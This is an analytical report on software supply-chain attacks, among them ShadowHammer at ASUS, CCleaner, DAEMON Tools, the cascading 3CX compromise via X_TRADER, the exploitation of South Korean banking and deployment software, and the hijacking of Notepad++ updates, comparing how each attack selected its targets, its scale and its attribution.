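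Revoking an abused certificate tells computers to stop trusting it. ASUS had used the two abused certificates to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files, including its tool for adjusting graphics cards, so revoking them could have caused warnings or failures in genuine programs on customers' machines. Kaspersky urged ASUS to revoke them anyway. A month after reporting the attack, Kaspersky found that ASUS was signing new software with one of them.

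Avast, by contrast, revoked Piriform's certificate within days and released CCleaner 5.35 with a new signature. Its job was probably easier, since Piriform sold only a few small programs while ASUS had to consider thousands of files for many kinds of hardware.

### How many ASUS computers ran the malware?

The published figures run from several hundred to over a million, mostly because they count different things.

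In *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), Kaspersky reported that more than 57,000 of its users had installed the malicious version at some point. Symantec's *ASUS Software Updates Used for Supply Chain Attacks* reports at least 13,000 affected computers among the company's customers, 80% belonging to consumers and 20% to organisations. Few people run two antivirus programs at once, so it seems fair to add the two figures, which gives a best-supported minimum of about 70,000 machines.

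Any higher figure is an estimate. Symantec thought the attack might have affected up to half a million systems, and CERT-EU repeated a figure of about 500,000. Kaspersky suggested "possibly" over a million, but said it could not work out the total from its own data. Kaspersky's users would make up about 11% of all victims if the total were half a million, and under 6% if it were a million. Either share is possible, and Kaspersky published no calculation that would let an outsider choose between the two totals.

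ASUS gave much lower numbers than Kaspersky. ASUS (2019) acknowledged malicious code on "a small number of devices" and said the cause was an attack on its Live Update servers. *Asus Challenges Kaspersky's Operation ShadowHammer Numbers* (Mott, 2019) reports that the company also told Bloomberg the attackers had got into "only several hundred" PCs. Mott thought there was too little information to decide between the two companies, and pointed out that both had a motive, since Kaspersky gains publicity from large attacks and ASUS had lawsuits to fear.

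But Symantec's figure alone shows that more than several hundred machines received the malware. ASUS was probably counting only the intended targets. Its description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, likewise counts a device as affected only if it installed the malicious version and met the "specific targeting conditions". This is a reasonable way to count the people whom the attackers were spying on, but it leaves out tens of thousands of owners whose computers ran the attackers' code and were spared only because their addresses were not in the table.

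The entry appeared in December 2025, seven years after the attack. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool* reported that the US cybersecurity agency then added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and urged federal agencies to stop using Live Update.

Nobody knows how many ASUS machines received a second stage. The attackers' server was offline by the time investigators looked, so they had no database like the one from the CCleaner attack. The tables show which few hundred devices the attackers wanted to enter, but not whether they succeeded.

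### What each method needs and gives away

The CCleaner attackers needed very little information in advance, because company domain names are public and they could infect everyone first and choose targets later. The ASUS attackers had to know the hardware address of each computer they wanted, and sometimes two addresses. This let them target a single person's laptop, while selecting by domain reaches whichever of a company's computers happen to run CCleaner.

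Changing the targets was also harder in the ASUS attack. The CCleaner attackers could edit the targets on their command server, and the change applied to every infected machine the next time it reported. To add a target, the ASUS attackers had to build and sign a new version of the malware and get it onto the target's computer through the updater. This is probably why Kaspersky found so many versions.

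The two methods gave the attackers different kinds of access. A PC with the malicious CCleaner contacted the attackers' server between three and four times on average over the attack, and the server could send it new code each time, even if it had not been selected before. An ASUS computer that was not on the list never requested more code. The attackers could have used it only by sending another malicious update, which they could do for as long as they controlled ASUS's update channel. The totals of 1.6 million CCleaner machines and half a million or more ASUS machines are therefore not comparable, although both are often described as the number of computers infected.

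Because the CCleaner attackers collected reports from every infected computer, they needed a server that could store data from more than a million machines, and it filled up. They logged in to it 83 times, and to the backup server 17 times, to install software, check progress and repair the database. Avast plotted these logins by hour and found that they roughly matched office hours, with little activity on Saturdays and almost none on Sundays. It took this as a hint that the operator lived four or five hours ahead of UTC, though several people in different time zones could have produced the same pattern. Other clues pointed to China, including a server set to the Chinese time zone, but Avast and Talos both warned that attackers can fake such clues.

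Anyone who obtained the CCleaner server also obtained the target lists and the names of the victims, so Avast could contact every company that had received the second stage. The ASUS attackers' server exposed much less, but they had to give a copy of the target list to every computer they infected.

Hashing the addresses hid them only briefly. A MAC address has twelve hexadecimal digits, and the first six usually identify the manufacturer, so an investigator who guesses the manufacturer correctly has only about 16.8 million possibilities left, which a modern computer can hash very quickly. Kaspersky recovered all of the 600 or so addresses but did not publish them, and instead offered a tool that let owners check their own machines. In *Unleash The Hash* (2019), the Australian security company Skylight Cyber described how it took the tool apart to extract the list. It then published 583 of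 the addresses, according to Tech Monitor, and complained that Kaspersky's approach did not serve the security community.

Kaspersky could not identify the victims even from the full list, so it had to ask owners who found a match to get in touch. The list did show who had made the network adapters, and from the VMware entries Kaspersky could guess that at least one target was a software engineer.

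Security firms took more than seven months to notice the quieter ASUS malware, compared with about four weeks for the CCleaner malware. Kaspersky thinks the ASUS attack was almost impossible to spot because the malware stayed silent on computers it wasn't targeting and had valid signatures. CCleaner had valid signatures too, so silence more likely explains the difference, but with only two cases it could also be luck. Talos came across the CCleaner malware while testing a new detection product with customers.

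### DAEMON Tools in 2026

Attackers still used server-side selection nine years after CCleaner. In early May 2026, Kaspersky discovered malicious code in DAEMON Tools, a program that opens disk images as if they were real discs. Kaspersky (2026) found that attackers had added malware to the installers from 8 April onwards. As with CCleaner, the installers came from the official website and carried the developer's valid signature. Kaspersky told The Hacker News (2026) that only the Windows version was affected. The developer, AVB Disc Soft, released a clean version soon after the disclosure.

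The malicious code ran when the computer started and contacted a server whose address closely resembled the product's real one. The attackers had registered that address on 27 March, less than two weeks before the first bad installer. The server could reply with a command to download and run another program.

Most machines received only a program that collected information. It gathered much the same details as CCleaner's first stage: the MAC address, the computer's name and domain, the installed software and the running programs, as well as the system's language setting. About a dozen machines, in government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations in Russia, Belarus and Thailand, then received a small backdoor that could download files and run commands. At one target, an educational institution in Russia, the attackers used this backdoor to install a more capable one, which Kaspersky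 named QUIC RAT.

Kaspersky saw several thousand attempts to infect computers through DAEMON Tools, in more than 100 countries, and about 10% of the affected systems belonged to businesses and other organisations. These figures cover only computers with Kaspersky's products, so the real reach must be larger. That may also be why so many of the known victims were in Russia, where Kaspersky is based. The attackers picked out a dozen of the several thousand machines, or one in a few hundred, compared with one in 41,000 for CCleaner. This makes the DAEMON Tools attack look less selective, but the CCleaner figure comes from the attackers' own database rather than one security company's customers.

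Kaspersky used what arrived on its customers' machines to work out how the attackers selected computers, and has not published any target list like the one on the CCleaner server. It is highly confident that the attackers used the collected information to choose targets, but does not know whether they wanted secrets or ransom money. It found Chinese text in the information collector but has not attributed the attack to any group.

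The attackers seem to have carried out the last step by hand. Some commands for installing the small backdoor contained misspelt file names, which would have stopped it from starting, so Kaspersky thinks someone was typing them.

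## How did one compromised program lead to another at 3CX?

In March 2023, attackers spread malware through the desktop app of 3CX, a company that makes software for business calls, chat and video meetings. They had entered 3CX through another company's trojanised program, which a 3CX employee had installed on his own computer. This was a cascading compromise, in which attackers use one vendor's software to compromise another vendor. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the attack, had never before found concrete evidence of one, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*.

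### From a retired trading program to 3CX's build systems

The first program was X_TRADER, which banks and their clients used to trade futures. Its maker, Trading Technologies, retired it in April 2020. Attackers broke into the company in 2021. That November they signed a trojanised X_TRADER installer with the company's certificate, and it was soon available on the company's website. Nobody has established how they did this. Trading Technologies told Zero Day that it had switched off everything that ran the program, which left little to examine.

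Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe* shows that the malware in the installer reported to an address on Trading Technologies' own website. The M.E.Doc backdoor had hidden its traffic the same way. In February 2022, Google researchers found that North Korean hackers had planted code on the site to infect visitors, but the researchers apparently missed the installer, which stayed there until August.

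The 3CX employee installed X_TRADER in 2022 (in April, according to CRN's *‘First’ Cyberattack Of Its Kind*). Malware in the program gave the attackers full control of his computer. Two days later, someone used his work credentials to log in to 3CX's VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the company network from outside. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, the attackers then collected more credentials, moved through the network and took over the build systems for the Windows and macOS apps. The malicious Windows version that customers received carried 3CX's valid signature.

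Mandiant has good evidence for each step at 3CX. The theft of the password is an inference, but the two-day gap makes any other explanation unlikely. Trading Technologies at first said it had not had time to verify Mandiant's findings, but it later did its own count of downloads of the compromised installer.

The company also objected to the term "supply-chain attack", because it had never supplied 3CX with anything. The lack of a supplier relationship doesn't change how the attackers got in, but it means that a review of 3CX's suppliers would not have found X_TRADER. Nobody has explained why the employee wanted a retired program that required a customer account. No published evidence suggests that the attackers steered him to it, and if they didn't, they reached a large software vendor by luck.

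### From 600,000 customers to fewer than ten machines

Krebs on Security (2023) reported that 3CX had more than 600,000 customer organisations and 12 million users. Many of them were never at risk. Cisco Talos (2023) noted that the attack did not affect 3CX's web version and that it was unclear how many people used the desktop app. Mandiant did not know how many customers had downloaded the malicious version, but 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, thought it was probably hundreds of thousands.

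Customers could get the malware by downloading the app from 3CX's website, but existing installations also updated themselves to the malicious version, according to the security firm Huntress (2023). Huntress sent its customers 2,783 reports of that version while it was monitoring about 8,000 machines with 3CX software, or roughly one report for every three machines. A third of 3CX's customers would be 200,000, which fits Galea's guess, although he was talking about customers rather than machines.

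On Windows, the malicious app waited seven days before fetching an icon file from the code-hosting site GitHub. The end of the file contained the hidden, encrypted address of a command server, which sent back a program that collected system details and browser history. Cisco Talos thought the attackers might have used this information to decide which victims to keep. Browser history can reveal more than the domain names that the CCleaner attackers used, because it can show what a person works on as well as who employs them.

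Nobody has published a count of the machines that received this information stealer. Galea said 3CX knew of only "a handful of cases" in which the malware had been triggered, Cybersecurity Dive reported. 3CX had a motive to give a low number, but the dates partly support his claim. Huntress dated the first sightings of the malicious updates to 22 March. A machine that updated that day would have contacted GitHub on 29 March, the day security firms exposed the attack, and the icon files disappeared from GitHub soon afterwards. The delay was probably meant to hide the malware, but it may also have kept the information stealer from reaching most of the infected machines.

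Some machines were infected early enough for the attackers to go further. Kaspersky's Securelist report *Not just an infostealer* (2023) describes a backdoor called Gopuram, which lets an attacker handle files and start programs on the victim's computer. Kaspersky had seen few Gopuram infections since 2020, but the number rose in March 2023 because of the 3CX attack. Even then, Kaspersky found Gopuram on fewer than ten of its customers' machines, and noted that the attackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* lists the defence industry as another target.

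The choice of victims suggests that the attackers wanted money, but Zero Day found no evidence that they stole any cryptocurrency before they were exposed. Mandiant linked them to North Korea with high confidence. Kaspersky named Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, with medium to high confidence.

### The other X_TRADER victims

Trading Technologies says 97 people downloaded the trojanised X_TRADER, the last on 26 July 2022. Symantec found it at four organisations besides 3CX. Two were in financial trading, and the other two were energy companies, one in the United States and one in Europe. In a BleepingComputer article that CISO2CISO reposted, Eric Chien of Symantec described the energy companies as power suppliers that feed the grid.

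Symantec thinks the attackers wanted money here too, since X_TRADER's maker also handles trade in energy futures. An energy company might therefore have the program for ordinary business reasons. But Symantec could not rule out that the attackers would later use their access for another purpose, and it did not know whether they had done anything inside the four networks.

Symantec saw these infections between September and November 2022, after the last download that Trading Technologies recorded. Zero Day suggests that the victims downloaded the installer in the summer and ran it later. Trading Technologies' records could also be incomplete, in which case its count of 97 is too low.

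### When does a chain of compromises grow?

Using one compromised program to compromise another can greatly increase an attacker's reach. Fewer than a hundred people downloaded the trojanised X_TRADER, but one of them gave the attackers a way into 3CX, which had 600,000 customers. Some of those customers presumably make software too, and the attackers could in principle have used them to reach their customers in turn.

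Whether such a chain continues depends on how many new vendors the attackers compromise, on average, through each one they have already compromised. That average is the product of three numbers: how many organisations run the malicious version, what share of them make software for others, and how often the attackers manage to corrupt those vendors' products. The chain tends to die out if the average is below one and to grow if it is above one.

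The inputs in this table are invented for illustration, although the 100 organisations in the first row are close to X_TRADER's 97 downloads.

| Compromised product | Organisations infected | Share that make software | Attackers' success rate | New vendors per vendor | New vendors at steps 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche trading program | 100 | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 |
| Common office program | 2,000 | 2% | 10% | 4 | 4, 16, 64 |
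| The same office program, caught early | 2,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 |
| Programmers' tool | 100 | 60% | 5% | 3 | 3, 9, 27 |

With the first row's figures, an attack would lead to an average of 0.25 further compromised vendors in total, so most such attacks would lead to none. But each of the 100 organisations has a 0.2% chance of becoming the next compromised vendor, so the attackers have about an 18% chance of getting at least one. The chain from X_TRADER to 3CX could therefore be one of the occasional cases where the attackers got lucky.

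The model assumes that every step resembles the one before, but the steps in real chains differ. 3CX had thousands of times as many customers as X_TRADER had downloads. If 2% of 3CX's customers made software, there were 12,000 potential next vendors, yet no published investigation has found that the attackers compromised any of them. The attackers may not have had enough time. If CRN's date is right, they took about eleven months to get from the employee's computer to a malicious 3CX release, and security firms detected that release within weeks. They may also not have tried, since they seem to have focused on cryptocurrency companies.

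The work required also limits how far the chain can grow. Attackers have to break into each vendor, find its build system and prepare malware for it, and a group that can handle five vendors at once will not be able to handle 64. Even with enough people, a growing chain would eventually run out of new vendors, because vendors share many of their customers.

### Did CCleaner open the way to ASUS?

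The 3CX attack that Mandiant investigated may not have been the first cascading compromise. In 2019, Kaspersky suspected that the 2017 CCleaner attack had helped the same group attack ASUS in 2018, though only one of the two versions of this idea describes a cascade.

One theory is that the attackers used the second stage of the CCleaner malware to enter ASUS's network and stayed there until they could send out malicious updates. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, called ASUS one of the main targets of the CCleaner attack and considered this a possible route. The nine months between the two attacks would have been enough time. But Kaspersky's full report on ASUS has no forensic evidence of how the attackers got in, and nothing comparable to the VPN login at 3CX.

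In the other version, the CCleaner attack supplied only the hardware addresses for the ASUS target list. Raiu thought this was possible but was not sure, according to Dark Reading's *Attackers Compromise ASUS Software Update Servers to Distribute Malware*. If so, the CCleaner attack gave the group information for the ASUS attack, but not access to ASUS.

The evidence that the same group was behind the CCleaner and ASUS attacks is indirect. Kaspersky found a newer version of ShadowPad, the spying toolkit from the CCleaner case, at other companies attacked around the same time as ASUS. One of its command servers was in a South Korean university's address range that Avast had already linked to the CCleaner attackers. Kaspersky then linked the attacks on these companies to the ASUS attack through similarities in the malware. The same group therefore seems likely to have carried out both attacks,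 but the claim that it got into ASUS through the CCleaner attack is only a guess.

Kaspersky found another case in which one compromised program may have led to another. Attackers had inserted malware into games from companies in Thailand and South Korea, apparently with an altered copy of a Microsoft tool that programmers use to assemble finished programs. The altered copy added malicious code when it assembled a particular game. A game developer may have downloaded the tool already altered, which would make the tool the first compromised program and the game the second. But the attackers could equally have swapped the tool after they broke in, and Kaspersky could not tell which had happened.

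### Faster chains through programmers' tools

Since 2025, attackers have built chains of compromised programs much more quickly by using software that programmers rely on. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spreads through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It steals developers' credentials and uses them to put malicious code into the packages those developers publish. Trend Micro notes that the worm needs no human operator once released, so its spread isn't limited by how much work attackers can do. Attackers uploaded the packages for a second wave between 21 and 23 November 2025. That wave involved hundreds of packages and more than 25,000 code repositories, according to *Second Sha1-Hulud Wave Affects 25,000+ Repositories via npm Preinstall Credential Theft* (2025).

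A month later, an attacker released a malicious version of the browser extension for Trust Wallet, a program for storing cryptocurrency, and stole about $8.5 million. According to The Hacker News (2025), the company said the attacker got the key for uploading new versions to Google's extension store from leaked developer secrets. The company thinks the second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm "likely" caused the leak.

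The evidence is stronger for a chain that began on 19 March 2026 with Trivy, a tool that checks software for known security holes. According to the security company Risk Ledger, a group called TeamPCP had also compromised KICS, another security tool, and LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to AI language models, within six days. Risk Ledger cites an estimate that LiteLLM is in about 36% of cloud environments. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) also traces the LiteLLM breach to Trivy, through stolen credentials and the right to publish new versions.

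The Trivy compromise led to the compromise of at least two more vendors in under a week, while the step from X_TRADER to 3CX took most of a year. Trivy's users were much more useful than X_TRADER's to an attacker who wanted to reach other vendors. Many of them publish software and run Trivy inside their build systems, which often hold the credentials for releasing new versions. With those credentials, an attacker can publish a malicious version without first spending months inside the company's network.

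Stolen credentials also make these chains harder to stop. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the whole campaign to one credential that attackers stole from Trivy's build system and nobody revoked. CloudSEK similarly found that removing the malicious files was not enough, because the attackers could still use other credentials they had stolen.

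## Why are South Korean software deployment systems attacked so often?

Lazarus, the North Korean group that Kaspersky blamed for the 3CX attack, has spent years attacking software that few people outside South Korea use. South Korean banks and government websites have long required visitors to install particular security programs, and companies manage their PCs with a few domestic tools. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these programs can use it against PCs across much of the country, and one who takes over a company's management server can run code on all the PCs it manages.

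### Security programs that bank customers must install

The requirement dates from the early days of online banking. A 1999 law made digital signatures as legally binding as handwritten ones, but browsers could not yet handle them, so banks supplied extra programs. In 2005, a thief stole money from a bank account after recording the owner's keystrokes, and the next year the government required protection against keystroke recording. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) reports that until 2014 the law prohibited alternatives that followed current security practice.

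The legal duty ended in 2015, but most banks kept the requirement as their own policy, according to Yun, Jeong and colleagues in *Too Much of a Good Thing*. They found that 11 of the 17 leading banks still refused logins without the programs. In their survey of 400 people, 97% of those who used online banking had installed the programs. The PCs of 48 volunteers had an average of nine such programs, and one PC had 24. Most of the volunteers were in their twenties, so the national average may differ.

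Once installed, such a program starts whenever the PC does and keeps running in the background. A bank's web page can send it requests to do things that browsers forbid web pages to do, such as reading files. If the program doesn't properly check where a request comes from, a malicious website can use it too.

Fixes reach these programs slowly because the banks, rather than the makers, distribute them. Yun and colleagues found that nine institutions were offering versions of one product with release dates ranging from February 2019 to August 2023. More than half of the volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier.

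### Patch servers inside companies

At 2 p.m. on 20 March 2013, computers at three South Korean broadcasters and four banks stopped working, because malware had erased their hard drives. Cash machines and mobile banking failed, though the broadcasters stayed on air. Martin (2016), in *Tracing the Lineage of DarkSeoul*, gives an early official count of about 30,000 computers and later reports of 45,000 to 50,000. (A group that claimed responsibility boasted of more than 180,000.)

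Several of the victims used servers from the antivirus company AhnLab to install updates on their PCs. The attackers logged in to these servers and sent out the malware as if it were an update. It installed with full system rights, and the users saw nothing. Most copies were set to start erasing data at the same minute, so administrators had no early failures to warn them.

AhnLab said that the attackers had used stolen passwords and that its customers, not AhnLab, controlled the servers, according to Computertrends' *South Korean cyberattacks used hijacked patch management accounts*. But a week later, according to the security blog eromang, news emerged that AhnLab's product had a flaw that let attackers skip the login. The blog names a management tool from Hauri, another antivirus company, as a second route for the attack.

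This attack took over the last part of the update channel, inside each customer's network. The attackers therefore had to break into each organisation separately, but each break-in gave them access to thousands of machines. They probably had plenty of time to prepare. On several victims' systems, investigators found a remote-control program compiled on 26 January, almost two months before the attack. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea, partly because the attack involved 22 internet addresses that North Korean hackers had used since 2009.

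Attackers returned to this method in 2024. That year's targets included systems for tracking equipment, preventing data leaks, controlling network access and managing documents, according to *Exploiting Trust*, a talk on North Korean attacks (Lyu, Kim and Jang, 2025). Security rules often require a company to have several of these systems, each with its own program on every PC.

### Hijacked updaters in 2013 and 2024

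Two South Korean cases were hijacked updates in the literal sense. On 25 June 2013, the updater of SimDisk, a file-sharing program, fetched a trojanised installer from the program's own download site. The file also installed the genuine SimDisk, so nothing looked wrong. Abendan's *Trend Micro Investigates June 25 Cyber Attacks in South Korea* reports the same method in a program called Songsari. The same day, other malware made government websites unreachable by flooding their two name servers with traffic. Abendan treats the SimDisk attack and the flooding as parts of one event but does not show that PCs infected through SimDisk sent any of the traffic.

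The other case prompted a joint warning in August 2024 from five South Korean bodies, including the intelligence service, the police and the military's cyber command. *North Korea-linked hackers target construction and machinery sectors* (Paganini, 2024) reports that attackers hijacked the updates of VPN software. According to Cybersecurity Help's *North Korean hackers target South Korea's construction and machinery sectors*, the software did not adequately verify who was sending an update, which let the attackers replace genuine update files with DoraRAT, a program for controlling a PC remotely.

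The authorities blamed Andariel, a North Korean group, for the VPN attack in April, and another, Kimsuky, for a separate campaign that used trojanised software with a stolen certificate against construction firms and local governments. SC Media quotes the authorities as saying it was unprecedented for both groups to attack the same sector at once. The published accounts of the warning name the sectors but do not give the number of infected machines.

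### VeraPort and the unchecked name on a signature

Because each bank asks for several programs, customers may also have to install one that installs the others. ESET's *Lazarus supply-chain attack in South Korea* (2020) explains how attackers abused one such installer, WIZVERA VeraPort.

A website that supports VeraPort holds a list of the programs its visitors need and where to download them. WIZVERA signs the list, so an intruder on the website cannot change it, but they can replace one of the listed programs with malware. VeraPort usually checked that a downloaded program had a valid signature, but never checked whose it was. The attackers could therefore sign their malware with any company's certificate, and they had illegally obtained two, one of them from the US branch of a South Korean security company. The ASUS updater had a milder form of this weakness, since it accepted files signed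 with any of ASUS's own certificates.

VeraPort could also compare each file's hash with the one in the signed list, which would have made the attack much harder, but each website had to turn this option on. ESET believes the attackers broke into websites, not WIZVERA itself. The method worked only on people who had VeraPort and visited a compromised site whose settings allowed the attack, so Lazarus used it sparingly. ESET found two malware samples delivered this way and did not know who the intended victims were.

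### Flaws in the login programs

Lazarus then turned to exploiting flaws in the mandatory programs. In April 2021 it broke into Initech, the maker of a login program called INISAFE, and found weaknesses that it later used in attacks through infected websites. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Identify Lazarus Group Behind Inisafe Hacking* reports that the police counted 61 victim organisations, 43 of them private companies, and found no stolen data or money. Daum News' *North Korean hacking group Lazarus behind cyber attack last year* says instead that the group "tampered with" one of Initech's products, which would make this a vendor compromise. The account that Lazarus exploited flaws seems better supported, because the intelligence service said the target was an outdated version of INISAFE.

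The attackers hacked a little over 210 computers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking*. That is about one in 50,000 of the PCs with the program. Yun and colleagues write that these attacks compromised over 10 million computers, but that is roughly how many had the program.

In March 2023, attackers used a flaw in another login program, MagicLine4NX, to get into an organisation that kept its internal network apart from the internet. NIS and NCSC's *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023), a joint warning from South Korea's intelligence service and Britain's cyber security agency, describes how the attackers hid a script in an article on a news site. The script ran only for visitors from certain ranges of internet addresses. If one of those visitors had MagicLine4NX, opening the article made the program run the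 attackers' code.

The attackers then used a previously unknown flaw in the system that passed files between the organisation's two networks, and its synchronisation function carried their malware into the internal network. The attack stalled when the malware tried to send a message back to the attackers through the same system, whose security policy blocked it. The two agencies believe that large amounts of information could otherwise have leaked.

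MagicLine4NX's maker released a fix that same month, but few PC owners had installed it when the intelligence service warned the public, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Famous Domestic 'Gongdong Injeungseo Login' Program Breached*. By then, the attackers had infected PCs at more than 50 organisations.

### Operation SyncHole

In November 2024, Kaspersky found Lazarus malware at a South Korean software company. Securelist's *Operation SyncHole* traces the infection to a visit to a news site. A script on the site's server redirected selected visitors to a website the attackers controlled. The address of the attackers' website imitated a product from the distributor of Cross EX, a program that lets the mandatory security software work with different browsers.

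Kaspersky thinks, with medium confidence, that this website exploited a flaw in Cross EX to start the malware. It could not establish exactly how, but the malware started from Cross EX in the same way at every victim. The infected PCs already had the newest version of Cross EX, so updating it would not have helped.

At the first victim, the attackers also used Innorix Agent, a file-transfer program that some financial and administrative tasks require. Their malware checked whether Innorix Agent was running on another PC on the company's network and, if it was, sent it a request to download a file. Innorix Agent did not check such requests properly, so it downloaded the attackers' malware. This worked with only one version of the program. Kaspersky found another download flaw before any attacker was known to have used it, and Innorix fixed both flaws in March 2025.

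The attackers in Operation SyncHole exploited flaws in deployment software already on the victims' PCs, rather than hijacking an update from Innorix or the maker of Cross EX. The operation was not a cascading compromise like the one at 3CX, although Kaspersky describes it as part of a strategy of "cascading supply chain attacks".

Kaspersky identified at least six victims, in software, IT, finance, semiconductors and telecommunications, and is confident there were many more. After Kaspersky responded to the first infection, the attackers changed their malware and attacked more often until February 2025. Kaspersky suspects they knew they had been discovered and wanted to use the Cross EX flaw while it still worked. They also typed some commands by hand, making a mistake in one, and working this way may have limited how many networks they could explore at once.

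### Breaches since late 2025

More recent attacks on South Korean finance are harder to link to deployment software. In September 2025, the ransomware group Qilin breached 28 asset managers at the same time, according to AhnLab's *September 2025 Security Issues in Korean & Global Financial Sector* (2025). The timing suggests the firms shared a supplier or a program, but it does not show which.

*Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* (Im, 2026) reports that another series of attacks had exposed personal data at seven financial firms by early October 2026. *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (Lee, 2026) describes suspected AI-assisted breaches that affected about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank and smaller numbers at two other banks. Neither article attributes the breaches to the mandatory programs or a management server, so they add little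 evidence against either. Operation SyncHole remains the most recent well-documented example.

### Should the programs go?

The best argument for the mandatory programs is that many customers' PCs already contain malware, and a bank may want to protect passwords even on those PCs. Some of the programs also collect details about the PC so that the bank can spot unusual transactions. But Palant (2023) objects in *South Korea's banking security* that one of the antivirus programs becomes active only on banking sites, usually after the PC has been infected. Yun and colleagues showed that a thief can falsify the details sent to the bank, because the program collecting them runs on the thief's own PC.

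They also found 19 security flaws in seven programs. One flaw let a malicious website run code on the PC. Others let a website record keystrokes, even those typed into other programs, by using the software meant to prevent such recording. The makers fixed or reduced all the problems, but one maker at first only blocked the address the researchers had used in their demonstration.

Yun and colleagues want banks to use standard browser features instead, such as WebAuthn, a method of logging in without extra software. The main obstacle seems to be the cost of switching. Banks have built their websites around the programs, and some makers said they could not remove a dangerous function because existing services relied on it. Customers are divided, with 52% saying they would not have used the programs given a choice and 44% considering them somewhat or very helpful. Ending the legal requirement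 in 2015 was not enough to make banks drop the programs.

The authorities have instead started to remove vulnerable programs from people's PCs. In 2023 they worked with antivirus companies to force the removal of MagicLine4NX, and in 2025 they turned this approach into a regular service called C-Clean, as Lyu and colleagues describe. This avoids the slow distribution through banks, but it relies on the antivirus companies' own power to change software on customers' PCs. Rewards of up to $7,500 are also available for reporting flaws, but only to South Korean citizens.

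Removing the login programs would leave the company management servers in place. Lyu and colleagues consider these servers essential and recommend testing them more rigorously and installing fewer such programs on each PC.

South Korea may soon weaken another protection, the separation of financial firms' internal networks from the internet, which the government required after the 2013 attack. According to *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026), the government now plans to replace that rule with an AI-based security framework, and a task force will draft the plan by early 2027. Experts in the article warn against easing the rule before other safeguards are ready. The MagicLine4NX case partly supports them, because separation did not keep the attackers out but did stop their malware from connecting back to them.

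### Many programs on nearly every PC

South Korea's standardised programs help explain why North Korean hackers keep attacking through them, since a flaw in one program can be used against most organisations in the country. But the number of attacks does not by itself show that standardising was a mistake, because South Korea would face these hackers whatever software it used.

Wide use is only part of the problem. Browsers are just as common, but their makers can send fixes directly to users, and researchers around the world examine them. The South Korean programs get much less scrutiny. Palant (2023), in *South Korea's online security dead end*, found that the South Korean makers relied heavily on secrecy and seemed to regard outside analysis as the main threat.

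Using a wider variety of programs would reduce the number of PCs exposed to any one flaw, but it wouldn't lower each PC's overall risk unless the PC also had fewer programs. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of knowing a usable flaw in any given program, independently of the others. A PC with one program would have a 5% chance of being open to attack, and a PC with nine would have a chance of 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Cutting the nine programs to two would lower the risk to about 10%, while replacing all nine with equally flawed competitors would leave it at about 37%.

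## How are updates swapped on a vendor's own servers?

An attacker can hijack updates by changing what the vendor's update server sends out, sometimes only the manifest, without touching the source code or build system. The M.E.Doc attackers did this in 2017 by altering the configuration of the vendor's web server. Between June 2025 and November 2026, attackers used similar methods against the text editor Notepad++, the backup program AOMEI Backupper, the antivirus program eScan, and cPGuard, a security suite for web servers.

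### Notepad++ and its hosting company

The maintainer of Notepad++ kept its website on a server shared with other customers of the hosting company. According to Security Affairs' *Nation-state hack exploited hosting infrastructure to hijack Notepad++ updates*, attackers had access to this server from June to 2 September 2025. They diverted update requests from certain users to their own servers, which replied with malicious manifests. The updater then downloaded and ran the program named in the manifest.

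The hosting company removed the attackers from the server by accident. Forrester's *When A Hosting Provider Becomes A Hostile Provider* attributes this to a routine update of the server's firmware and kernel, the core of its operating system. But the attackers still had valid credentials for the company's internal services, which let them redirect update traffic until 2 December.

Most of the known attacks happened after the attackers had lost the server. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports malicious updates in late July and early August, none for about six weeks, then more from mid-September to the end of October. The pause began weeks before the attackers lost the server, so the loss cannot explain it, and the loss did not prevent them from starting again.

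Kaspersky saw attacks on about a dozen machines belonging to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT service provider in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. The attackers targeted these machines but are not known to have controlled them, because Kaspersky's products blocked the attacks.

The total number of targets must be higher, because the security firm could see only its own customers. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that the attacks had also affected organisations in the United States and Europe, including energy companies and software developers, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack*. They noted that system administrators often use Notepad++, so an attacker who controls an administrator's copy may gain access to much of a company's network.

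The attackers presumably chose their targets by internet address, since an update request reveals little else about a user. Their early malware collected details about the machine, then installed Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that real attackers also use to control computers remotely. In October they also began using a custom backdoor called Chrysalis. Kaspersky (2026) noted that the attackers replaced their malware and servers about once a month, so a company that searched only for traces of the October malware could have missed an earlier infection.

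Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-aligned group. The group has spied on governments and telecom companies since at least 2009, mainly in Southeast Asia and more recently in Latin America. The victims in Vietnam, the Philippines and El Salvador fit that pattern.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, had earlier blamed a different Chinese group, Violet Typhoon, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*. In December he had also suggested that the attackers might be redirecting traffic from inside an internet provider. Both attributions point to China, but Rapid7's seems better supported because the company analysed the backdoor itself.

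After the attack, the maintainer moved the website to another host and added the missing signature checks for the installer and the manifest. Older copies of the editor lack these checks until their owners upgrade.

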